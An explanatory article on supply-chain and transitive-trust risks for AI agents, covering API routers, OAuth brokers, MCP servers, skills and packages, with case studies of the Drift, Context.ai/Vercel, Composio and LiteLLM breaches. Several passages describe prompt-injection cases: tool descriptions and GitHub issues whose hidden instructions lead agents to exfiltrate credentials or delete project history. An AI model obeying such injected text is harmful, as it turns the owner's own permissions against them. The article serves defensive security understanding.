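# Transitive trust in AI agents that use third-party APIs, plugins and model providers

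## How an agent comes to depend on services it did not choose

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It may search the web, answer an email, edit a file or place an order. Almost every agent relies on other parties' code to do this. Agents send text to models that other companies run, act through accounts at other companies and load software that strangers wrote, and each of these suppliers has suppliers too. An upstream service is any outside service, package or supplier whose output or code the agent relies on, directly or through others. Transitive trust is trust extended to a party nobody chose to trust, because a trusted party relies on it.

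*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can perceive its surroundings, keep state between turns, make and carry out plans, and change its environment by calling tools or messaging other agents. Most of the dependence on suppliers comes with the last of these abilities, since a chatbot that only returns text needs little besides a model.

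### One assistant and its suppliers

In a hypothetical example, a freelance programmer has an assistant that reads her email, drafts replies and edits her project code. The assistant runs on her laptop and reaches everything else through APIs, which are interfaces that let one program call another, usually over the internet.

The language model runs elsewhere. The assistant sends it the task and the conversation so far, and the reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured instruction that the assistant's software executes, such as to run a command or send an email. The programmer did not want an account with every model company, so her requests go through an API router. This is a service that sits between an agent and one or more model providers and can read and change what passes between them. When she picks a model by name, the router's operator decides which company's machines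 run it.

She uses an integration broker for email and code, a company that holds many users' OAuth tokens and calls other services on behalf of their agents. An OAuth token is a credential that lets one service act on a user's account at another without the password. With her tokens, the broker can open her Gmail and change her code on GitHub.

Web search comes from an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi explain in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) that the agent's application is called the host in the protocol. The host opens a client connection to each server, and the server wraps an outside service. The programmer's MCP server runs on her laptop and passes queries to a commercial search API.

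She has also installed a skill, which is a package of written instructions that tells an agent how to do a task. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as a text file with a name and description at the top and instructions below, plus any scripts or reference files. Her skill writes release notes, and its instructions call for a second skill, by another author, that reads a project's history.

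The chain looks like this:

- assistant → router → model provider
- assistant → broker → Gmail and GitHub
- assistant → MCP server → search API
- assistant → release-notes skill → project-history skill
- assistant → ten software packages → thirty further packages

The programmer chose seven of these: the assistant, the router, the broker, the MCP server, the first skill, Gmail and GitHub. Those seven brought in the other forty-three: the model provider, the search company, the second skill, the ten packages that the assistant's developers picked, and the thirty that those ten need. The total of fifty leaves out the broker's cloud host, the router's support staff and everyone else with a password at one of these companies.

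The numbers are invented, but measured chains can be far longer. Jia and colleagues built a tool that recovers a skill's dependencies from its text and scripts, and ran it on 1.43 million public skills. In an extreme case, a web-design skill names three other skills and no packages, but those three skills bring in 1,754 packages. The tool detected direct dependencies in only about 37% of skills. The median ratio of inherited to direct dependencies is 0.5, but at the 99th percentile it is 130. Skills inherit 72% of their package dependencies from npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages) and 73% of those from PyPI (its Python counterpart) through other skills. All these figures depend on the researchers' own tool, which scored 0.95 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and false dependencies and has a maximum of 1, when tested against 500 skills that two people had labelled by hand.

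The programmer probably could not have looked all this up beforehand, since only 1.4% of skills include fields that could declare dependencies. A single installation can also bring several kinds of component. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin may bundle skills, subagents, MCP servers and hooks, as *@skills* (2026) describes. Part of the chain may not even exist when the programmer chooses a skill. An agent first loads the skill's name and description, then its full instructions when a task calls for them, then other files as needed. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the complete set of dependencies therefore need not exist even when the skill becomes active. Sometimes the agent itself chooses the dependency. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) notes that agents find and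 install packages programmatically, without a person who might notice a misspelled package name.

### What an upstream service can be trusted with

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" as the fourth entry (OWASP, 2025). According to the definition quoted in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (Cox, 2026), these arise when third parties provide "agents, tools, and related artefacts they work with", and the artefacts "may be malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". OWASP's examples include models and their weights, plug-ins, datasets, other agents, MCP interfaces, registries and update channels. Its earlier list for language-model applications concentrated on static dependencies, which developers set before release,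 whereas agents assemble their capabilities while they run.

The definition covers any link in the programmer's chain, near or far, but doesn't specify what she could lose at each one. She can judge this better by asking what the service holds or supplies. The four main possibilities are credentials, code that runs locally, model replies, and the tool descriptions or results that the model reads.

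Credentials are the simplest case. The broker holds tokens for the programmer's Gmail and GitHub accounts. A thief who copies them can read her mail and change her code from another computer without going through the assistant, so no safeguard inside the assistant can help. Only the token's permissions and how long it stays valid limit what the thief can do. Credentials can also leak from one agent to another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-lead of the OWASP list, gives the example of a coding agent whose powerful GitHub token leaks, during a handover, to an agent meant to have few privileges. An attacker who can send requests to the weaker agent can then delete a private repository or make it public.

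Packages, skill scripts and the local MCP server are code on the programmer's own machine. Unless she has confined them, they run with her permissions, so a compromised package can read any file she can, including saved passwords and keys. The assistant only has to load the package; the model doesn't have to decide anything. Reading the source of the component she chose may not reveal the threat: *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists among its threats a legitimate MCP server that turns harmful through its dependencies while its own code stays the same. Jia and colleagues looked for skills that depend on axios, a popular JavaScript package that attackers had compromised. They found 3,413, of which 3,345 had inherited the dependency. These figures measure exposure, not infection. The install instructions that the researchers inspected did not pin the package to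 one exact release, so whether a given user received a bad version depends on when the installation ran.

Model replies matter because the assistant turns them into actions. The router and the model provider see everything the assistant sends, which for this programmer includes client email and unpublished code. Either company, or an intruder at either, could change the tool call in a reply, and the assistant would normally execute it because an altered call looks like any other. A less serious failure is a weaker model answering under the name of the one she pays for, in which case she might notice only that the work has got worse.

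The least familiar item is text. An MCP server sends the model a description of each tool and, after each call, a result. Either can do damage without containing code. Chu describes malicious servers whose tool descriptions carry hidden instructions that lead an agent to send private data out. In Sotiropoulos's version, a GitHub tool returns output that suggests further steps, which the agent treats as part of the job and carries out with its own credentials. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) observes that such a server can steer the agent while following the protocol perfectly. Checking that messages have the right format therefore does not catch it. For the programmer's assistant, this kind of trust has no clear end, because the search API returns text from web pages, and the people who wrote those pages, none of whom is among the fifty, can also put words in front of the model.

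One supplier may hold several of these at once. The local MCP server, for example, both runs code and supplies text. A failure can also spread from one to another, as when code on the laptop finds a stored token. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) concludes that a company can trust an agent's output only after verifying which model, tools and other agents helped produce it.

### Why agents differ from ordinary programs

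Much of this also applies to a web shop or a payroll system. Stolen tokens and poisoned packages existed before language models. Agents add three difficulties, the most basic of which is that a model does not reliably distinguish information from instructions.

When a search result contains a hostile sentence, an ordinary program normally just displays it, but an agent adds it to the prompt, next to the owner's request. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the user's input as an instruction. A language model, however, only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word,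 from all the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give them less weight, which lowers the success rate of attacks, but David C doubts that anything will remove the problem as parameterised queries did for databases. According to *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026), manipulating a data source, a memory store or a tool can be enough for an attack, without breaking into servers or altering a model's weights.

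With a conventional API, the developer writes the calls into the program in advance, whereas with MCP the model selects them while the program runs (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge*). Majeed and colleagues point out that a reviewer can read a program's source and list every place where it calls a library, but cannot make such a list for an agent's tool calls. Those calls therefore have to be checked as they are made. Of the 1,723 open-source MCP applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, 62.8% require no approval before a tool runs, and 20% have neither an approval step nor a list restricting which tools the model may use. In one chat application, the model's request goes straight to the tool and the software only logs it. These figures come from public code on GitHub, and commercial products may be stricter.

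The last difficulty concerns authority and is known as the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the time-sharing company Tymshare. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to write debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

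According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a program that a less trusted party induces to misuse its legitimate authority. Checking for particular file names would not have helped much, because the staff would have had to keep adding names. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would hand over a capability for the debugging file, and the attack would fail because no user had one for the billing file.

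The programmer's assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has her authority over mail, code and files, and it acts on text from parties who have none. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent GitHub issues, which are problem reports that other people post about a project. One issue contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outsider and delete the project's history. The developer had granted every permission the agent used, and the log shows normal tool calls.

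I think Hardy's remedy would only partly work here, because David C argues that the language model is "inherently confusable".

The compiler's purposes were fixed in its code, and it lacked only a way to state them. An agent infers its purposes from text, including text supplied by an attacker, so it may present the right capability for the wrong purpose. Narrow permissions still limit the damage. David C advises designers to assume, as a worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant that followed this rule strictly could not read a stranger's email and change code in the same session, and the programmer wanted it largely for such work.

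### How small risks add up

Suppose that each upstream service has a probability p of a serious security failure in a given year, and that the failures are independent. One service gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. All n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, an assumed figure, the chance of at least one failure a year is about 7% for the seven services the programmer chose, 18% for 20 services, and 40% for all fifty. To lower the risk for all fifty to 7%, each service would have to be about seven times as reliable, failing roughly once in 700 years. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses similar multiplication in its formal rule for passing trust scores along a chain.

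The formula is crude. It uses the same p for a large email provider and a package with one volunteer maintainer, though this is easy to fix by multiplying the separate values of 1 − p. It also treats every upstream failure as harmful to the programmer, when the stolen data may belong to other customers or the bad release may be removed before she updates.

The assumption that services fail independently is the more serious problem, because many services share suppliers. Two MCP servers may use the same package, and the router and the broker may rent machines from the same cloud company. Suppose that half of each service's 1% risk comes from one supplier common to all fifty, and the other half is specific to that service. The chance of at least one failure in a year then falls from 40% to about 23%, but the chance that all fifty fail in the same year rises from practically zero to 0.5%. The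 expected number of failures hardly changes, but more of them happen together. If the shared supplier fails, a backup service that depends on it fails too.

Sharing of this kind is common. Jia and colleagues measured how unevenly skills' dependencies are spread, using a normalised Gini coefficient, where 0 means an even spread and 1 means that everything depends on a single target. They found 0.925 for dependencies on other skills and 0.944 for packages, compared with 0.87 in earlier research on npm. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey of MCP servers on the open internet, cites work on npm in which one vulnerable package could expose hundreds of thousands of projects. It compares the MCP ecosystem to npm's early years, with many single-author packages and little security review. A widely shared package is also a better target, since one successful attack reaches everyone who depends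 on it, so its p may well be higher than that of an obscure package.

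## Context.ai, Vercel and Composio: stolen access tokens

The programmer's integration broker holds tokens for her Gmail and GitHub accounts, and similar tokens for its other users. Between August 2025 and May 2026, intruders stole tokens from three companies that held them for others. With the tokens, the intruders could enter people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

### How an OAuth grant works

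Before OAuth, people who wanted one service to use their account at another usually had to give it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The outside service had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could access everything the password protected. The owner could cut off one service only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any of these services exposed the password.

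OAuth gives each service its own credential. When the programmer connects her broker to Gmail, the broker sends her browser to Google, where she signs in. Google shows her the permissions the broker has requested. If she consents, Google sends her browser back to the broker with a code, which the broker exchanges for an access token. The broker never sees her password, and the token doesn't pass through her browser.

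The permissions are called scopes. Each scope covers certain data and operations, so a token for Google Calendar does not give access to Google Contacts. The broker attaches the token to every request, and Google checks it before responding.

Access tokens expire, usually after an hour at Google. An agent that sorts mail overnight can't ask its owner for consent every hour, so the broker can also obtain a refresh token. It sends the refresh token only to Google's authorisation server, which returns a new access token. The broker must also identify itself with a client secret, a kind of password for the application. Nylas, a company that connects applications to email accounts, warns that every refresh fails if an application keeps sending an old client secret. A thief who finds the refresh tokens and the client secret at the same company can keep obtaining access tokens until somebody ends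 the grant.

Changing the password may not end this access. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists surviving password changes among the dangers of OAuth tokens. Security companies often repeat this claim, but it is too broad for Google accounts. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a password change cancels access and refresh tokens that include mail scopes. However, programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting platform, keep their access even if they read mail, and some mail sessions that are already open continue until their access token expires. The rule does not apply to a grant that covers only a calendar or stored files. If the programmer changed her password, her Gmail connection would therefore probably end, but a connection to her Google Drive would not.

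A Google refresh token also stops working if the user removes the application from her account or if nobody uses the token for six months. Neither helps much when a thief is using the token without her knowledge.

### The Drift thefts of 2025

Salesloft, a sales software company, offers an AI chat agent called Drift, which businesses connect to their customer databases at Salesforce. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, concluded that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. The intruder searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that Google knew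 of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the number of confirmed thefts may be lower.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. When Google published its analysis on 26 August, Salesloft still believed that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Because the intruder had stolen tokens, they did not need to break into Salesforce or Google. Google now advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

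### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai makes AI agents. In June 2025 it released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents help build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* of 19 April 2026, an outside service, which the company does not name, handled those actions.

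Vercel hosts websites and web applications for developers. It was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for AI Office Suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings in Google Workspace, Google's email and office services for organisations, appear to have allowed this. Through this access, Vercel's customers came to depend on Context.ai's security, though most of them had probably never heard of the company.

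The attack probably began in February 2026, when Lumma Stealer, a program that copies passwords and other login data, infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* draws on the stolen data, which the security company had obtained. The computer's browser history showed searches for Roblox game cheats, a common source of this malware. The thieves got logins for Google Workspace and for several services that Context.ai used to run its products. Hudson Rock calls the link to the later attack "highly probable" because its database has no other infection at Context.ai, which is decent circumstantial evidence. Trend Micro treats the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement, but that statement describes only the later intrusion.

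In March the intruder entered Context.ai's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and probably copied the OAuth tokens of some AI Office Suite users. The intruder used one of these tokens to enter the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, then reached the employee's Vercel account and Vercel's internal systems. Vercel has not disclosed how the intruder got from the Google account to its systems. Trend Micro suggests the intruder may have used a shared login, credentials found in email or files, or another connected tool.

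In the last step, the intruder reached customers' environment variables, which are named settings that a hosting company passes to a program when it runs. Developers commonly keep database passwords and API keys in them. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody could read the value back. It encrypted the other variables too, but its systems could decrypt them for an authorised reader, and the intruder now had that authority. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder listed and decrypted variables that customers had not marked. Vercel found no evidence of access to the marked ones.

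Customers had to mark each variable as "sensitive" individually, and Trend Micro estimates that a single project commonly has 10 to 30 variables. A company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials at Vercel, many of which give access to other services. After the attack, Vercel made "sensitive" the default for new variables, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The people at risk found out late, and those who could have acted earliest were roughly the last to know. Hudson Rock had the stolen Context.ai logins more than a month before Vercel announced the breach. It argues that cancelling those logins immediately would have prevented everything that followed. That may be true, but the claim also promotes its services. Context.ai noticed the AWS intrusion in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected and shut the environment down.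 It did not yet know that the intruder had probably taken tokens, and the shutdown did not cancel any tokens the intruder had copied.

On 10 April, OpenAI warned a Vercel customer that one of their API keys had leaked. The customer later wrote on X that the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is one customer's report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach at that time. Vercel published its first bulletin on 19 April, and Context.ai learned of the token theft through Vercel and its own further checks. Vercel contacted a limited group of customers about their exposed variables. It then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional accounts, which it disclosed on 22 April. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

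Context.ai and Vercel each partly blamed the other, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. Context.ai had kept powerful tokens where an intruder could get at them, and Vercel had let an employee give an outside company broad access to a work account. Requiring an administrator to approve such grants would probably have stopped the attack at Vercel, whatever happened at Context.ai.

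Some early accounts also misdated the attack. Trend Micro first said it began around June 2024, a year before Context.ai released the product involved. On 21 April 2026 the company corrected the start date to February 2026, which shortened its estimate of the attack's length from 22 months to about two. Google keeps Workspace's OAuth logs for six months by default on many subscriptions, so anyone checking for intruders would still have logs for all of a two-month attack but only the end of a 22-month one.

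Nobody has publicly established who carried out the attack. Someone using the name of the ShinyHunters hacking group offered the data for $2 million, but a Google analyst thought the seller was probably an imposter. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers' work because of their pace and their knowledge of Vercel's systems.

### Composio and its 5,001 GitHub connections

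In the Vercel case, the stolen token belonged to one employee. Composio, by contrast, is an integration broker whose whole business is connecting other people's accounts. Developers build agent products on its platform, and the users of those products connect their GitHub, Gmail or Slack accounts through it.

On 21 May 2026 Composio disclosed that someone had broken into its internal systems. According to Composio (2026), the attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, before gaining a foothold in an internal agentic tool that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failed connections. The attacker used this tool to gain greater access to automated systems that repair such failures. The attacker then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox, the confined environment where Composio runs agents' tool calls, and eventually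 could run any code there.

Composio has not published enough detail to show exactly how the monitoring tool was compromised, but the sequence resembles Hardy's confused deputy. A monitoring tool that can trigger repairs has some of the repair system's authority, and whoever controls the tool can use that authority.

Of the 5,042 leaked connections Composio listed, 5,001 were to GitHub and 12 were to Gmail; 19 were Composio's own test accounts. Composio put the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies around 1.7 million active connections. It has not disclosed what the attacker did with the tokens. Kapoor (2026) notes in *The Composio Breach* that a GitHub token can let its holder read and change private code, depending on its scopes.

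The attacker also probably had access to a cache (temporary storage) containing 5,241 API keys, which customers' software uses to call Composio. With a stolen key, an outsider could pose as the customer and ask Composio to act through connected accounts. Until the breach, one of Composio's interfaces could also return an account's access token if the customer had turned off a masking option. Composio now always hides the token.

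The "10,242 doors" in Kapoor's subtitle are the sum of the GitHub connections and the API keys. The figure for connections is more certain than the figure for keys, because Composio confirmed that the connections had leaked but said only that the cached keys were more likely than others to be compromised.

It is also somewhat unclear how the attack started. In a separate notice within its bulletin, Composio reported that the attacker had compromised some employees' Gmail OAuth tokens. Some of Composio's auxiliary systems used magic links, which are emailed links that log a person in, so anyone who could read an employee's mail could get into those systems. Kapoor says that the attack began with a stolen Gmail token and that the attacker used a magic link to get into the monitoring tool. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* gives the same order, but it isn't independent support, since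 both articles promote the products of Material Security, which monitors OAuth access.

Composio attributes the foothold in the monitoring tool to repeated probing, and says the attacker abused the Gmail route from its staging system, a test copy of the service. That wording would also fit an attacker who was already inside and took the Gmail tokens from there. Kapoor's order may be right, but Composio's published account doesn't connect the two events in that way.

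### What Hyperagent and its users could see

Users who chose Hyperagent, an AI agent product, also relied on Composio, which Hyperagent had chosen to connect their accounts. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) records day by day what a company in Hyperagent's position could find out.

Late on 21 May, Composio told Hyperagent that the breach affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent's customers. Hyperagent notified those customers the next day. On 23 May, Hyperagent's own investigation found unusual activity relating to its Composio account, and Composio could no longer rule out that other kinds of token had leaked. Hyperagent switched off every connection through Composio. By 24 May, it had built a page where users could see which accounts they had connected, how each connection worked and whether it was still active.

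The suspected period of exposure also widened. Composio advised customers to check their GitHub activity from 1:05 to 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. Hyperagent warned of possible exposure from 06:00 UTC, about two hours before the start of Composio's period.

Hyperagent's own systems were not at fault. It could search its logs and confirm that particular tokens no longer worked, but only Composio could find out what the attacker had copied. Hatz AI, another Composio customer, had a similar experience. According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first indicated that Hatz AI was unaffected, then late on 23 May recommended that all users replace their API keys and reset every connected account.

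Composio's early messages were not necessarily careless, since an investigator who has found 5,001 stolen tokens cannot yet rule out others. But an all-clear in the first two days of a breach is weak evidence, and a company that uses the breached service may do better to disconnect at once and reconnect later, though this means a few days without it.

### Why deleting a connection may not kill the token

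A token is a string of characters that the provider that issued it, such as Google or GitHub, accepts until it expires or the provider cancels it. When a Hyperagent user clicked "disconnect", Hyperagent removed the token from its own system but did not tell the provider to cancel it, so a copy elsewhere would still have worked. Composio warned its customers that the same was true of connections they deleted on its platform.

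To disable the token, someone has to notify the provider. Many providers have a revocation address to which the broker can send the token. The user can also sign in to the provider and remove the application from the list of those with access. This works even when the broker is offline or no longer trustworthy, but the user has to know which name to look for. Hyperagent's users had to look for "Composio", a company that many of them may not have known they were using.

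Vercel's customers faced a similar problem. Deleting a Vercel project removes the stored copy of a database password, but the database still accepts that password. Vercel therefore told customers to replace the exposed secrets before deleting anything.

Composio revoked the tokens it could across about 100 services, but had trouble with two groups. The first was OAuth connections that the provider refused to cancel on request. Google, for example, rejected revocation requests for applications that a Workspace administrator had approved for the whole organisation, and for applications whose registration had been deleted or disabled. Composio found that tokens for both kinds of application could still be valid. If an application had been approved for the whole organisation, an administrator had to remove it from the organisation's settings.

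API keys were harder to revoke. The user creates a key at the provider and pastes it into the broker's form, and the broker often cannot cancel it. Composio could revoke keys at only six companies, including Cloudflare and Vercel. For most others, users had to visit each provider, delete the old key and create a new one. Hyperagent's notice of 24 May still listed Vercel among the services whose keys only the user could cancel, although Composio had reported revoking Vercel keys that morning. A user who relied on either notice alone could easily have misjudged which keys were still active.

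Composio estimated that there were some connections it could not revoke, fewer than 5% of the total. If it held about 1.7 million connections, that could still be as many as 84,000. It also asked more than 50 providers, including OpenAI, Notion and Shopify, to find and cancel exposed credentials themselves.

### What the mass revocation broke

The emergency measures interrupted much legitimate work. Composio immediately cancelled the 5,241 cached API keys and acknowledged that this might have taken customers' live products offline. It then required everyone else to replace their keys. Its first advisory about possible leaks went out at 5 a.m. on 23 May, and at 11 p.m. the same day it began deleting every key created before the previous night. Products stopped working if their developers missed the message during those 18 hours, which fell on a Saturday.

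Composio also limited existing keys to the internet addresses that each customer had used in the two weeks before the attack. This locked out some rightful owners, because anyone on a virtual private network or with a changing address could receive an error even with a valid key. Composio offered customers without fixed addresses a new key with no address restriction.

One of the leaked GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to the code for its live service. The company responded by obfuscating its code, starting with the login systems, and deliberately took its dashboard offline while it did so. Users whose tokens it had revoked had to go through the consent screens again.

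Hatz AI stopped using Composio entirely. It offered replacements for eight of the fourteen integrations it listed, several of them through MCP servers run by the services themselves. It had no official replacement for the other six, including Gmail and Google Calendar, and suggested that users might connect through Zapier or Make. Both are also intermediaries between applications, so users who followed this suggestion would still have depended on a third party for the connection.

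### Is a broker worth the risk?

A broker has advantages. The programmer's assistant needs access to several services, and without a broker the tokens would probably be stored on her laptop, where a single poisoned package could read them all. A broker can keep the tokens away from the agent, record each use and cut off a connection centrally. The May clean-up depended on this central control, which let Composio cancel tokens at about 100 services for customers who might otherwise have taken weeks to find them, or never have looked.

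The same store is attractive to thieves. Keeping everyone's tokens in one place doesn't necessarily raise the average loss, but it makes the losses happen together, as with the shared supplier in the earlier calculation. A breach rarely takes everything, though, and Composio lost about 0.3% of its connections as far as it could tell. A competent broker may also be harder to break into than the average laptop, although many more people will try.

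OpenCode, which makes software for coding agents, faced a similar trade-off. Its Console service stores a team's API keys for model providers so that team members can use the models without seeing the keys, but a breach of Console can then expose them. In October 2026 someone got into an old Console system that OpenCode was about to retire. The breach affected 1.4% of Console users and may have exposed their keys for providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*.

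After the Composio breach, Hyperagent began building its own connections to GitHub and Google's office services. Its users will then have one fewer company to trust, but Hyperagent will have to store and secure the tokens itself. Whether this is safer depends on whether Hyperagent protects them better than Composio did, which an outsider can't easily judge. Direct connections look like the better choice for a product that needs two or three services, but a broker will often be the only practical way to offer a hundred. The remaining task is then to limit what a stolen token can do.

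### Limiting what a stolen token can do

Narrow scopes are the most obvious protection. Google advises developers to request each permission when a feature first needs it, such as calendar access when a user presses a calendar button. AI Office Suite instead obtained "Allow All" permissions from the Vercel employee. Employers can block such grants in their Workspace settings, although some staff will then have to wait for approval.

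Sometimes the provider doesn't offer a narrow enough permission. Material Security gives the example of an application that looks for receipts in email. Google's full-mailbox scope can't limit the application to messages labeled "receipt", so the user has to grant access to the whole mailbox or do without the application. An assistant that answers mail also needs broad access, because it must read messages to determine which ones matter.

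A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. TechRadar's *Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex* reports that OpenAI restricted both the scope and the lifetime of the GitHub tokens that its coding agent Codex receives for a task. This works well if the token covers one task and comes without a refresh token, but less well when an intruder is inside a broker. The suspicious activity at Composio lasted just over eight hours, during which an intruder could have copied each new one-hour token. At Drift, the thieves also took the refresh tokens, so the short lifetime of the access tokens offered little protection.

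Forgotten credentials are an even greater risk. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces three stolen GitHub tokens to a master key that had been public for months. Composio plans to show each API key only once, when the customer creates it, so that an intruder who later gets into the account cannot read the key there. The company also recommends replacing keys regularly.

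An address allowlist makes a stolen key useless except from the customer's own machines. For a company whose servers have fixed addresses, this is easy to set up and effective against a thief who copies a Composio key and uses it from another computer. It doesn't protect against someone running code inside Composio, because that person doesn't need the customer's key. An allowlist at Composio also has no effect on a stolen GitHub token, which the thief can use directly with GitHub.

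Composio has also announced a system in which customers hold their own encryption keys. Composio could not then read the stored tokens by itself, and an intruder who copied the database would get only encrypted text. Encryption under the supplier's own keys is weaker, as Context.ai's case suggests. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to services, infers from the successful use of the stolen tokens that Context.ai either had not encrypted them or had left the decryption key within the intruder's reach.

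Customer-held keys would not fully protect tokens, because an agent cannot use an encrypted token and something has to decrypt it for every call. If this happens on the broker's machines, an intruder who can run code there may capture the tokens in use. The tokens of customers whose agents are idle would stay safe, and at a broker with over a million connections these could be most of the tokens. Customers could also withdraw their keys as soon as they heard of a breach, without waiting for the broker to act, though any token the intruder had already captured would still need to be cancelled at the provider.

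## LiteLLM: a poisoned package in the software agents run on

Forty of the programmer's fifty upstream services are software packages, and one of them could well be LiteLLM, an open-source Python package that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way. Providers use different request formats and report errors differently. LiteLLM translates between them, so a developer can switch models by changing a name. It can also retry failed requests, fall back to another provider and track costs, as Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* describes.

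A developer can build LiteLLM into a program as a library. An organisation can also run the LiteLLM Proxy, a separate server that acts as an API router between all its programs and their models. In both forms LiteLLM needs keys for the model providers, and a thief with those keys can run models at their owner's expense. The machine running LiteLLM often holds cloud and database logins too.

Many people have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it. Integrity360 lists CrewAI, DSPy, Browser-Use and OpenHands, all widely used for building or running agents, among the products that depend on it. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch, who discovered the March 2026 attack, was testing an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor, and the plugin installed LiteLLM, according to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026).

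### From a security scanner to the package index

On 24 March 2026 criminals published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. LiteLLM's developers were victims, unlike the dishonest operators of some routers. The attackers reached the developers through Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known weaknesses.

Trivy's own compromise had begun on 28 February, when a bot exploited a flaw in its build process and stole an access token. Aqua's clean-up left some of the access in place, according to the security company Endor Labs, quoted in Paganini's *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to release an infected version of Trivy. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version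 labels of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub.

LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish its code, installed Trivy as a safety check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses: the pipeline did not fix Trivy to a known version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The infected scanner could therefore read LiteLLM's publishing credentials, which it did not need for scanning.

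TeamPCP used those credentials to upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, bypassing GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source code. Endor Labs found 12 lines in the PyPI package that were not in the source, so reading the public code would not have revealed them. A list of LiteLLM's dependencies would not have included Trivy either, because LiteLLM used it only to build releases. The programmer's count of fifty services leaves out such build tools.

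The added code collected passwords, cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, cryptocurrency wallets and command history, according to OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026). The code also installed a background service that could fetch further instructions. In version 1.82.7, the code ran only when a program loaded the proxy component, but in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if nothing there used LiteLLM.

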